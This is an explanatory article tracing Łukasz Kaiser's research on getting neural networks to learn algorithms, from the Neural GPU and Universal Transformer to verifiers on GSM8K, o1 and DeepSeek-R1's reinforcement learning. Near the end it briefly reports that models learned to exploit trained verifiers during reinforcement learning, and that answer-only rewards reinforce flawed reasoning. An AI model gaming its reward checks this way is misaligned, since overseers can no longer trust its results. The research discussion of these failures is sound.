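# Łukasz Kaiser on teaching neural networks to learn algorithms and reason

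## Kaiser's background and the problem of learning an algorithm

Łukasz Kaiser is a computer scientist who moved from mathematical logic into deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. With seven others, Kaiser co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most other current language models. He later worked on OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out its working before it answers. In much of this work, he and his colleagues were trying to get a network to learn a procedure that works on cases unlike those in its training data. Over a decade, they tried first to do this by changing the design of the network and later by training models to reason in text.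 These were all team projects, but Kaiser contributed to both approaches and has explained in public how he thinks they connect.

### From automata to neural networks

Kaiser received his MSc from the University of Wrocław and his PhD from RWTH Aachen in 2008. He then held a tenured research post at Université Paris Diderot, where he worked on logic and automata theory. Automata theory is the study of simple abstract machines and the problems each kind can solve. One such machine reads symbols in order and has only a few internal states.

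In *Learning Powerful Models*, a talk for the OpenAI Forum, Kaiser (2025) said that he had been a fan of AI from an early age and had first wanted to build a brain with computers. Few people wrote doctorates on neural networks when he was starting out, so he wrote his on logic. He remembered automata theory as a much less busy field, where a researcher could leave for a few years and come back to the same unsolved problems.

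He joined Google in late 2013 and worked in Google Brain, its deep learning group. He co-wrote TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks, and two smaller libraries, Tensor2Tensor and Trax. In mid-2021 he moved to OpenAI, which still listed him as a researcher in October 2025. He seems to have left since, as the notes for *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, an interview with him released by the podcast Unsupervised Learning on 3 June 2026, describe him as a "former researcher at both Google Brain and OpenAI". The notes don't mention a leaving date or any new post.

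Kaiser says that when he came to deep learning, many researchers were beginning to give up the belief that a model could be computationally powerful or learnable, but rarely both. By "computationally powerful" he means that a model can use more memory and more steps on a given input. He uses "learnable" more loosely, for a model that training can in practice bring to good performance. Researchers had expected a powerful model either to memorize its training examples and be useless on anything else, or to be almost impossible to train. Kaiser dates the first real combination of the two to a 2014 paper on sequence-to-sequence learning by Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, and colleagues, who trained deep networks to translate whole sentences.

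### What it takes to learn addition

Memorizing examples and learning a procedure can look the same from outside, and binary addition is a good place to see why. It is an algorithmic task, meaning that one fixed procedure solves it for inputs of any size. Write the two numbers one above the other and start at the right. At position i there are two bits, aᵢ and bᵢ, and a carry cᵢ from the position before (the first carry is 0). Then:

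sum bit: sᵢ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is odd, otherwise 0

next carry: cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is at least 2, otherwise 0

Three bits have eight possible combinations, so a table with eight rows, plus the instruction to move one place left and repeat, is enough to add numbers of any length.

A network in training gets only pairs of numbers with their sums. Suppose the numbers have at most 20 bits. There are 2⁴⁰ such pairs, about 1.1 trillion, so nobody would train on all of them. The usual test is to hold some pairs back and see whether the network adds those correctly. Passing it rules out plain memorizing, but doesn't show that the network has learned the procedure, because the held-back numbers are no longer than the ones in training. A network trained on 20-bit numbers has learned to add only if it can also add 200-bit numbers. Researchers use the term length generalization for giving correct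 answers on inputs longer than any seen in training.

A network can do well even on that test without having learned addition. For example, it might work out each sum bit using only the bits at that position and at the 20 positions to its right. It would never make a mistake on 20-bit numbers, since no carry can come from further away, and it would rarely make one on random 200-bit numbers. A carry passes through a position only if the two bits there differ, which happens half the time, so the chance of 20 such positions in a row is about one in a million. The network would therefore get fewer than one in 5,000 of these sums wrong. But when 1 is added to a number that consists of a 0 followed by 199 ones, the carry has to travel the full length of the number. The network can't detect that carry from 20 positions, so it gets the answer wrong. A high score on long random inputs is therefore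 good evidence that a network has learned something that extends beyond its training lengths, but weaker evidence that it has learned addition.

Kaiser prefers to introduce the problem by asking whether machines can learn from less data. His example is San Francisco's driverless taxis. One could take him to the Metro but not over the bridge to Berkeley, whereas a person with that much driving practice in the city could drive anywhere in California. The comparison is suggestive but only a rough measure of ability, because where a company lets its cars go also depends on permits and caution. Addition is a cleaner test because the correct answer is known for numbers of any length.

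### Recurrent networks and the fixed-size state

The networks that Sutskever and colleagues trained for translation were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It first turns the token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It then combines this vector xₜ with a second vector, the state hₜ₋₁, which is all that it keeps from the earlier tokens. The result is a new state,

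hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

together with a probability for every token that might come next. The function f has the same weights at every step. This is recurrence: applying the same learned operation again and again, each time to its own previous result.

That seems to be what addition needs. If each step supplies one pair of bits, starting from the right, the state only has to hold the carry, which is a single bit. In the terms of Kaiser's former field, a machine with two states can add numbers of any length.

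The task is harder for a recurrent network if it reads all of the first number before the second. Its state then has to hold the whole first number, and for n bits there are 2ⁿ possibilities to tell apart. A state of 1,000 values, each stored with 16 bits, holds at most 16,000 bits. No amount of training can make the network handle numbers longer than that, and in practice it would lose track far sooner. Recurrent networks are also slow to train because each step has to wait for the state from the previous one, which makes the work hard to spread over many processors.

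### Attention and the Transformer

Attention removes the fixed-size state. It is a mechanism that lets each position in a sequence draw information directly from other positions, however far back they are. For each position the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all the positions available to it. A close match gives a large weight, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. For a whole sequence, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the Transformer paper writes this as

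Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large, and softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Nothing has to squeeze through a single state, because the vectors for every earlier token stay available. The price is that the memory grows with the text, and so does the number of comparisons.

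To predict the next token, a Transformer turns each token in the text into a vector and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between positions, and then applies a small network to each position separately. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

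The original Transformer was a translation system with an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, which processed the source sentence, every word could attend to every other word. The decoder, which generated the translation, could attend to the source and to the words already generated, but not to later ones. GPT models use only a decoder. During training the whole text is already available, so the model can process all positions at once. Kaiser thinks Transformers are in some ways easier to train than recurrent networks because they don't have to process the text step by step.

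Yet without recurrence, a standard Transformer applies a fixed number of layers per token, however hard the problem is. The original had six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder. Later models have many more, but they still use the same number to complete "2 + 2 =" as to produce the answer to a calculation with hundreds of dependent steps. A longer input gives each layer more positions to look at, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of operations that leads to the next token.

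A Transformer could still do addition in principle, because addition has a shortcut. The carry into a position depends on the nearest place to its right where the two numbers have the same bit. If both bits there are 1, a carry arrives; if both are 0, or if there is no such place, none does. One look back therefore replaces the whole chain of carries, and attention can do this. But training may not produce a form of this rule that works across 150 positions when the examples never required more than 19. Plenty of other tasks have no known shortcut. For example, the best known general way to find out what a computer program does after a thousand steps is to run the steps. Kaiser and colleagues worked on networks that can vary their number of steps both before the Transformer, with the Neural GPU, and after it, with the Universal Transformer.

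### Gradients, chains of thought and rewards

All of these networks start with more or less random weights and improve by gradient training. For each example, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the right one. In next-token prediction, the loss is large when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, moves all the weights a little in that direction, and repeats this over a great many examples.

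A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. It lets the model take more sequential steps than its fixed number of layers allows in one pass, without changing the network, because each new token takes another pass through all the layers and later tokens can attend to earlier ones. A model that writes down the carries one by one can, in principle, take as many steps as the numbers have bits.

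How to train such a chain is less obvious. The training data may contain the right answer to a problem but no text leading up to it. The program also can't simply trace an error in the answer back through the chain. Kaiser points out that writing the chain means picking particular words, and a choice between words does not change smoothly with the weights, so calculus can't show which way to adjust them.

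Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and reward. The model writes an attempt, a rule or program checks the final answer, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Training still uses gradients, but of the probability of the model's own text, which changes smoothly. The method needs problems whose answers can be checked and a model that already gets some of them right, because attempts that never succeed bring no reward to learn from. Kaiser accordingly describes reasoning models as starting from a network already trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token.

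A reward that depends only on the final answer also doesn't favor length generalization if all the practice problems are short. A chain of thought using a rule that works only for short numbers gets the same reward as one that adds correctly at any length.

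## 2015 to 2018: networks designed to carry out algorithms

### The Neural GPU

The recurrent networks of the early 2010s could not do long multiplication, because the work it takes grows faster than the length of the numbers, while a recurrent network does a fixed amount of work per symbol. These networks were also limited by a fixed-size state. In 2014 Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka tried to get around that limit with the Neural Turing Machine, a network that reads from and writes to a separate memory.

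In principle such a machine can learn any algorithm. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, thought it was too sequential to train. It carries out one small operation after another, so a long computation turns into a very deep network, which is hard to optimize and impossible to spread over many processors. It also reads its memory by taking a weighted average over all the cells, so each small operation involves the whole memory. Picking one cell at a time would be cheaper but would call for reinforcement learning, which they thought did not yet work well enough. (Kaiser had a similar complaint about reasoning models ten years later, since they write one token at a time.)

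Their own design, the Neural GPU, does many small operations at once, like the graphics processors it is named after. The input is two binary numbers, each written lowest bit first, with a symbol for the operation between them. Two d-bit numbers make n = 2d + 1 symbols. The network works on a grid of n rows and 4 columns, with 24 numbers in each cell. It turns each symbol into a vector and writes these vectors down the first column. The other columns start at zero and serve as scratch space. The network then applies the same operation to the whole grid n times and reads the answer from the first column.

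That operation consists of two gated convolutions in a row. A convolution computes a new value for each cell from the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, using the same weights everywhere in the grid. If s is the current grid, one gated convolution replaces it with

CGRU(s) = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B),

where

u = σ(U′ ∗ s + B′) and r = σ(U″ ∗ s + B″).

Here ∗ stands for convolution and ⊙ for multiplying two grids entry by entry. U, U′ and U″ are the learned weights of three convolutions, and B, B′ and B″ are learned constants. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. Where an entry of the update gate u is 1, the old value stays, and where it is 0, a newly computed value replaces it. The reset gate r controls how much of the old grid goes into computing the new values. The gates let a cell keep a value for many steps and prevent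 the gradient from fading during training.

The network has only about 30,000 weights, however long the input is. Each convolution moves information by at most one row, but n repetitions are enough to carry it from one end of the input to the other. Since both the grid and the number of steps grow with n, the total work grows with n². Long multiplication also takes roughly n² single-digit operations, so the network does enough computation to make it possible.

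Kaiser and Sutskever had a better argument that the Neural GPU was powerful enough, drawn from work close to Kaiser's old field. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, based only on each cell's neighbors. A Neural GPU is much the same, apart from its gates and continuous values. Computer scientists already knew of a cellular automaton that multiplies two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n.

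They trained the network on numbers of up to 20 bits and compared it with two recurrent networks. One was an LSTM with attention, a type then used for translation, and the other had a stack added as memory. The table gives the share of answers with every bit right.

| Task | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
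| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |

The LSTM, which had about 200,000 weights, failed on more than a quarter of sums only five bits longer than its training examples, and it could not fit the training data for multiplication. Kaiser and Sutskever found no errors by the Neural GPU at any length they tried. They stopped at around 2,000 bits only because their software could not go much further. Some models trained on only 100 addition examples per length, or about 2,000 in all, still added 200-bit numbers well, but multiplication never worked with so few examples.

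### Getting the network to train

For each of these results, Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 models, trying three values for each of six training settings (3⁶ = 729) and a different random start for each model. Many of the models generalized to 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few reached 2,000 without error. The 100% in the table therefore describes only the best models. All of the models had trained on the same kind of examples, so they had to be tested on long numbers to find out which ones still worked at that length.

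Two of the training methods dealt directly with the difficulty of learning one operation that has to work at every step. The first was a curriculum, which orders examples from easy to hard. For instance, the network moved from 6-bit to 7-bit numbers only after it got a set share of the 6-bit cases, such as 90%, completely right. One batch in five instead used a random length between 1 and 20, so the network also saw some longer examples from the start.

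Kaiser and Sutskever called the second method parameter-sharing relaxation. A network that must use the same weights at every step is hard to train, because a change that helps at one step may hurt at another. They therefore began with six separate sets of weights and used them in rotation, so that the network could do different things at different steps. They added a penalty to the loss for the distance between each set and the average of all six, and raised the penalty as the network progressed through the curriculum. Once it reached the full training length, they replaced the six sets with their average and continued training. With this method, almost all of the 729 models fitted the training examples for multiplication, which the network had trouble doing otherwise.

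They also used dropout, which sets a small random share of the values in the grid to zero during training. This presumably teaches the network to store information with some redundancy. No multiplication model reached 2,000 bits without dropout.

When Kaiser and Sutskever switched to writing the numbers in decimal, they did not manage to train any model to do long multiplication with these methods, even after enlarging the vectors from 24 numbers to 128. The other tasks did work in decimal at that size.

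### What random tests missed

A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained the Neural GPU to multiply decimal numbers in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. They used vectors of up to 512 numbers and a curriculum that went through different number bases. A model with 128 numbers per cell failed when it started on decimal numbers or went from binary to decimal. It succeeded when it learned multiplication in base 2, then base 4, then base 10, but struggled when base 5 replaced base 4.

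They also checked which of the earlier training methods mattered by training models from about 15 random starts on each of 13 tasks. Relaxation helped the models fit their training data but did not increase the share that generalized. With dropout, slightly fewer models fitted the training data, but more of them generalized. Fitting the examples and finding a rule that works beyond them seem to be partly separate problems.

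Price and colleagues then looked for inputs that would make a seemingly successful model fail. One of their models was almost perfect on random decimal multiplications of up to 100 digits. It correctly computed 2 × 2, but with 99 zeros in front of each 2, its answer had a string of stray digits among the zeros. One trained model got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits wrong when they were padded this way. A random 100-digit number almost never begins with 99 zeros, so random tests would not have revealed the problem. Models from different random starts failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several models could remove the errors.

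Averaging did not help with long carries, where all the models failed. In binary addition, a carry starts at a position where both bits are 1, which happens with probability 1/4, and each further position passes it on with probability 1/2. The chance that a given position starts a carry that runs at least 20 further places is

1/4 × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 4.2 million.

A 2,000-bit sum has about 2,000 positions where this could happen, so about one sum in 2,100 contains such a carry. In a test of 1,000 random sums, there is a 62% chance that none has a carry that long.

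Price and colleagues found that their addition models typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places. A network that looked only a fixed distance back would fail in the same way, although the failures alone don't prove that the models worked this way. Adding examples with long carries to the training data did not solve the problem, because the training numbers had only 20 digits. The models then usually handled carries of length 20 but not of length 30. The perfect score at 2,000 bits in 2015 therefore does not show whether those models had learned addition.

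In decimal, a position passes a carry on with probability only 1/10, so random examples contain even fewer long carries. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 decimal addition models that differed only in their random start, and measured how long a carry had to be before each model was wrong half of the time. For 94% of the models, that length was between 7 and 9 digits, but 5.5% did much better, reaching at least 33, and the best reached 112. They roughly extrapolated that finding a model that could carry across 1,000 digits would take about 200 million tries.

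Better engineering made training much more reliable, but the trained models still made mistakes. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, dropped the relaxation method, added gates that move data to a neighboring cell, and replaced the smooth functions σ and tanh with versions made of straight lines. All five of their binary multiplication models got close to 100% of the output bits right on numbers ten times longer than those in training, and above 90% on numbers a hundred times longer. They also trained a model on decimal multiplication without first training it on other bases, though they wrote each decimal digit in binary. But a single wrong bit makes a product wrong, and even their best model got 19 of 1,024 products wrong at the greatest length. Most of the models also made a few mistakes on short examples, sometimes on ones from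 the training set.

### The Universal Transformer

By then Kaiser and colleagues had published the Transformer, which handled language far better but had a fixed number of layers. In *Moving Beyond Translation with the Universal Transformer*, Gouws and Dehghani (2018) described a split in the field, in which the Transformer did poorly on tasks as simple as copying a string, while the Neural GPU and similar models failed at large-scale translation. The second criticism was a little harsh, because Kaiser and Samy Bengio had already extended the Neural GPU to translation in 2016, but no single design was good at both kinds of task.

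The Universal Transformer was an attempt at one. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, a paper of which Kaiser was one of five authors, replaced the Transformer's stack of different layers with a single layer that the model applies again and again. Let Hᵗ be the table of vectors, one for each position, after t steps. The next step is

Aᵗ⁺¹ = LayerNorm(X + Attention(X)), with X = Hᵗ + Pᵗ⁺¹,

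Hᵗ⁺¹ = LayerNorm(Aᵗ⁺¹ + Transition(Aᵗ⁺¹)).

P contains fixed numbers that encode the position and the step. Attention works as in the standard Transformer, and Transition is the small network that follows it. LayerNorm rescales each vector to keep its values in a steady range. The learned weights are the same at every step, so the model can take more steps without more weights.

Dehghani and colleagues showed that the Neural GPU is a special case of this design. If the attention part passes its input through unchanged, the transition is a convolution, and the number of steps equals the input length, the design becomes a Neural GPU. With attention, the network can also move information over any distance in a single step. Given enough memory and a number of steps that grows with the input, a Universal Transformer can in principle carry out any computation. Kaiser describes it as more computationally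 powerful than a standard Transformer.

The model can also learn how many steps to take at each position, using a rule that Graves had devised for recurrent networks. After each step it computes a halting probability between 0 and 1 from the vector at that position and adds it to the earlier ones. When the total passes a threshold just below 1, the position stops and its vector stays fixed while the other positions continue. If the threshold is 0.99 and the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.4, so the position stops after the third step. At each step the model mixes the new vector into the old one, weighting the new one by the halting probability. The last step's weight is instead the amount needed to bring the total to 1, which is 0.2 in this example.

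With the halting rule, the model took more steps on harder questions. On bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories, it averaged 2.3 steps per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. The rule also helped on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when people can guess it only from the wider context. Perplexity, the usual measure for this test, is lower when the model gives the right word a higher probability. The standard Transformer scored 7,321, and the Universal Transformer with halting scored 142, after 8.2 steps on average. Versions with exactly 8 or 9 steps scored 202 and 239, so the gain didn't come just from taking more steps. Even with halting, the model got only 19% of the words right.

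To test length generalization, Dehghani and colleagues trained on strings of 40 decimal symbols and tested on strings of 400. During training, they started the position numbers at a random offset to encourage the model to rely on relative positions. The table shows the share of correct symbols and, after the slash, the share of fully correct answers.

| Model | Copy | Reverse | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
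| LSTM | 45% / 9% | 66% / 11% | 8% / 0% |
| Transformer | 53% / 3% | 13% / 6% | 7% / 0% |
| Universal Transformer | 91% / 35% | 96% / 46% | 34% / 2% |
| Neural GPU | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Repeating one layer clearly helped. The model copied 400 symbols in a row correctly in 35% of cases, which would almost never happen if its errors were spread evenly at 9% per symbol. It seems to have copied some strings correctly and made many errors in others. It got only 2% of the sums right, too few to suggest that it had learned a procedure for addition. As Dehghani and colleagues pointed out, the comparison with the Neural GPU is somewhat unfair, because only the Neural GPU had a special curriculum. The Neural GPU's perfect scores also come from the 2015 work, which used hundreds of runs per result. Still, the more general model was much worse at the tasks that had motivated this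 line of work.

The Universal Transformer did better than the standard Transformer at English-to-German translation, scoring 28.9 against 28.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The two models had the same number of weights, but the Universal Transformer uses its weights several times and so does more computation. The 28.9 came from a version with a fixed number of steps, because the halting rule made translation slightly worse.

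### Repeated layers since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have returned to repeated layers as a way to let a language model compute for longer without writing more text, and they now judge them mostly on ordinary benchmarks rather than on length generalization. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that can run its four middle layers any number of times. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it solved none after one pass through those layers and 35% to 42% after 32 passes, depending on how strictly one reads the answers. A conventional model with twice as many weights, trained on five times as much text, still did much better. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens of text, and their models with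 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched standard ones with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. In their controlled tests, repetition did not help a model store more facts, but it made the model much better at combining them. Repeating layers saves weights rather than computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, found that a model with 410 million weights and four repetitions predicts text about as well as a standard model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion.

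## 2021 to 2024: from checking written solutions to training the reasoning

The Neural GPU and the Universal Transformer carried out the steps of a procedure as operations on vectors inside the network. At OpenAI, Kaiser worked on a project that had a model write the steps down instead. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and ten co-authors, including Kaiser, trained GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of the time, to solve math problems stated in ordinary sentences, without changing its Transformer design.

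### Grade-school problems in ordinary words

For this work they built GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 math problems, of which 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing. Contractors wrote the problems and worked solutions. Each solution takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person gets. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides 96 by 16 to get 6.

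Kaiser's earlier networks had to learn arithmetic, but Cobbe and colleagues gave GPT-3 a calculator because it often made arithmetic mistakes. The calculator filled in the result whenever the model wrote a calculation in a marked format, though the model still had to work out which calculations to do. The contractors who wrote GSM8K's problems avoided reusing templates, so that a test problem would not be a training problem with new names and numbers. GSM8K therefore tests whether a model can apply operations it has already seen to a new story. It doesn't test length generalization, because the test problems need no more steps than the training problems.

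After fine-tuning (further training) on the example solutions, which wrote out the steps, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the test problems. It solved only 5.2% when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to give just the final answer.

But a written solution can go wrong at any step. The model could not go back and correct a mistake, and an early mistake usually made the later steps wrong too. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes eight steps without an error only 43% of the time.

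### Choosing among 100 solutions

Cobbe and colleagues dealt with this by letting the model try many times and training a verifier to choose among the attempts. They first fine-tuned a model, the generator, for two passes over the training problems. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, about 750,000 in total, and a program labeled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. The verifier started as a copy of the generator and learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For a test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

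They fine-tuned the generator for only two passes over the training data because further training made its attempts too similar. Its single best guess kept improving, but a set of 100 guesses became less likely to include a correct one.

With a verifier, the 6-billion-weight model did slightly better than a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion weights that gave one answer per problem. The gain was about the same as from making the model 30 times larger. But each answer took more computation. The computation needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so writing 100 solutions with the small model takes over three times as much as writing one with the large model, and scoring them about doubles that. The method also needed a large training set. With few problems, the verifier seems to have memorized their answers. OpenAI announced that its system had scored 55% on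 a test where a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

With the 6-billion-weight models, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, and then it fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the answers from several of the top-scored solutions improved the results further. This worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200.

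Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on rough signs of a good solution instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The labels were also unreliable, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In the cookie problem, a model that just added the 4 and the 2 would get the correct answer, 6. The program would label this solution correct, and the verifier would learn from it as if the reasoning were sound. A verifier can sometimes overcome such labels, presumably because bad reasoning more often leads to wrong answers. Cobbe and colleagues show one solution with a correct answer but faulty reasoning that the verifier rightly gave a low score.

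This is much like the problem with the addition networks, which gave right answers on random tests without having learned addition. Some evidence suggests that how a model reaches a right answer helps predict how it will do on harder problems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this in science, math, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions from different AI models, and used these comparisons to predict how well the models would do on harder questions. On average, the predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only benchmark scores. In math, however, the method did no better than the baseline in three of the five half-year periods tested, so the evidence is weaker for problems like those in GSM8K.

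### How large a model would have been needed

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on GSM8K without a verifier and found that accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, a model would need 10¹⁶ weights to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 has.

In 2025 Kaiser recalled the result a little differently, saying that the models had reached about 35% and that 60% seemed to require "hundreds of trillions of parameters" (weights), with too little text on the internet to train such a model. The paper gives no figure for 60%, but a straight line from 35% at 175 billion weights to 80% at 10¹⁶ gains about 9.5 points per tenfold increase and reaches 60% at about 80 trillion. Kaiser's figure is thus probably a few times too high, which is a small error for such a rough extrapolation, and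 nobody could have built a model of either size.

In his talk, Kaiser moved directly from this curve to reasoning models without mentioning the verifier. But the verifier had already raised the score to about 55% without a larger model, so writing and checking solutions was improving results well before o1.

GSM8K is now saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are all too close to the top to show which model is better. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, already gave this as a reason to use harder tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks as highly saturated, after comparing the gaps between the top five models' scores with the uncertainty in those scores.

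### o1 and Kaiser's part in it

A verifier can pick out a good solution, but it doesn't make the generator better at writing one. If all 100 attempts are wrong, choosing among them doesn't help. Reinforcement learning instead uses the result of each attempt to change the model that wrote it.

OpenAI trained o1 this way and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI, the model learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed. The GPT-3 models of 2021 had no way to recover from an error. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm and showed users only a summary of the chain of thought.

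Kaiser was clearly one of the main people involved in o1, but OpenAI's credits do not support the claim in some profiles that he led the work. They list him as one of seven people under "Leadership" for reasoning research and mark another of the seven, Jerry Tworek, as the overall leader. Tworek and Mark Chen, who is also among the seven, had co-written the GSM8K paper. In his blog post *Jakub and Szymon*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credits Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with driving the first ideas behind the reasoning work, together with Sutskever and Kaiser.

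### How reinforcement learning trains a chain of thought

Suppose that partway through the cookie problem a model gives "96" a probability of 30% and "86" a probability of 70%, and the program that draws the next token picks "86". A tiny change to the weights might make the probabilities 31% and 69%. Usually the program would still pick "86", and the final answer would stay the same. Occasionally it would pick "96" instead and the answer would change abruptly, which ordinary gradient training can't handle.

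What does change gradually is the chance that the model gets the answer right. Let π(o|q) be the probability that the model writes the text o in response to question q, and let r(o) be the reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

J = Σ π(o|q) r(o),

where the sum runs over every text the model could write. There are far too many to add up, but the training program can estimate the gradient of J, written ∇J, from a few samples. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

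∇J = the average of r(o) ∇log π(o|q) over texts sampled from the model.

The formula contains the gradient of the text's probability but not the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from any program that checks an answer.

In practice, the program first subtracts a baseline b from the reward r. The difference, A = r − b, is called the advantage. A fixed baseline makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1.

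Say the model writes four chains of thought for the cookie problem and only the first ends in 6. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. With their mean, 0.25, as the baseline, the advantages are +0.75 for the correct chain and −0.25 for each of the other three. The estimated gradient is

¼ [0.75 ∇log π(o₁) − 0.25 ∇log π(o₂) − 0.25 ∇log π(o₃) − 0.25 ∇log π(o₄)].

A small step in this direction generally makes the correct chain more likely and the others less likely. Because the baseline comes from the same four chains, the average step is a quarter shorter than with a fixed baseline, but its direction is the same. If all four chains are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

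The logarithm of a chain's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so every token in a chain gets the same advantage. Training therefore discourages useful steps in chains that fail and reinforces pointless steps in chains that succeed. Over many samples this tends to even out, because useful steps occur more often in successful chains. But a chain that adds 4 and 2 to get 6 cookies receives the full reward every time. Reinforcement learning based on final answers therefore has the same flaw as the verifier's labels, and now it affects the model that writes the solutions.

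### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known published example of this kind of training comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) created R1-Zero by training a language model of 671 billion weights without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt received a reward for a correct answer, which a fixed rule checked in math and test cases checked in code, and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

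Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, uses the mean reward of the group as the baseline, and then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example with four chains, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. For each attempt, the training program maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − βD.

Here ρ is the probability of the attempt under the current weights, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. These probabilities differ because the program collects 8,192 attempts at a time and uses them for 16 successive updates. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once an update has moved a probability past that limit in the desired direction, moving it further brings no gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier version of itself, and β, which was 0.001, sets the penalty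 for drifting.

The main math test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its chains of thought also grew longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model began to check its work and try other methods, and at one stage it suddenly used "wait" much more often. Reinforcement learning was not the only source of these habits. Guo and colleagues note that the original model's training data included a good deal of math and code, as well as some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

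They chose not to use a trained verifier for reasoning problems because they had seen models learn to exploit one during large-scale reinforcement learning. In 2021, a trained verifier's mistakes had already become a problem when it chose among more than 400 solutions. Reinforcement learning searches through millions and makes the ones it rewards more likely. A fixed rule for checking the final answer is harder to exploit, but it doesn't check the reasoning.

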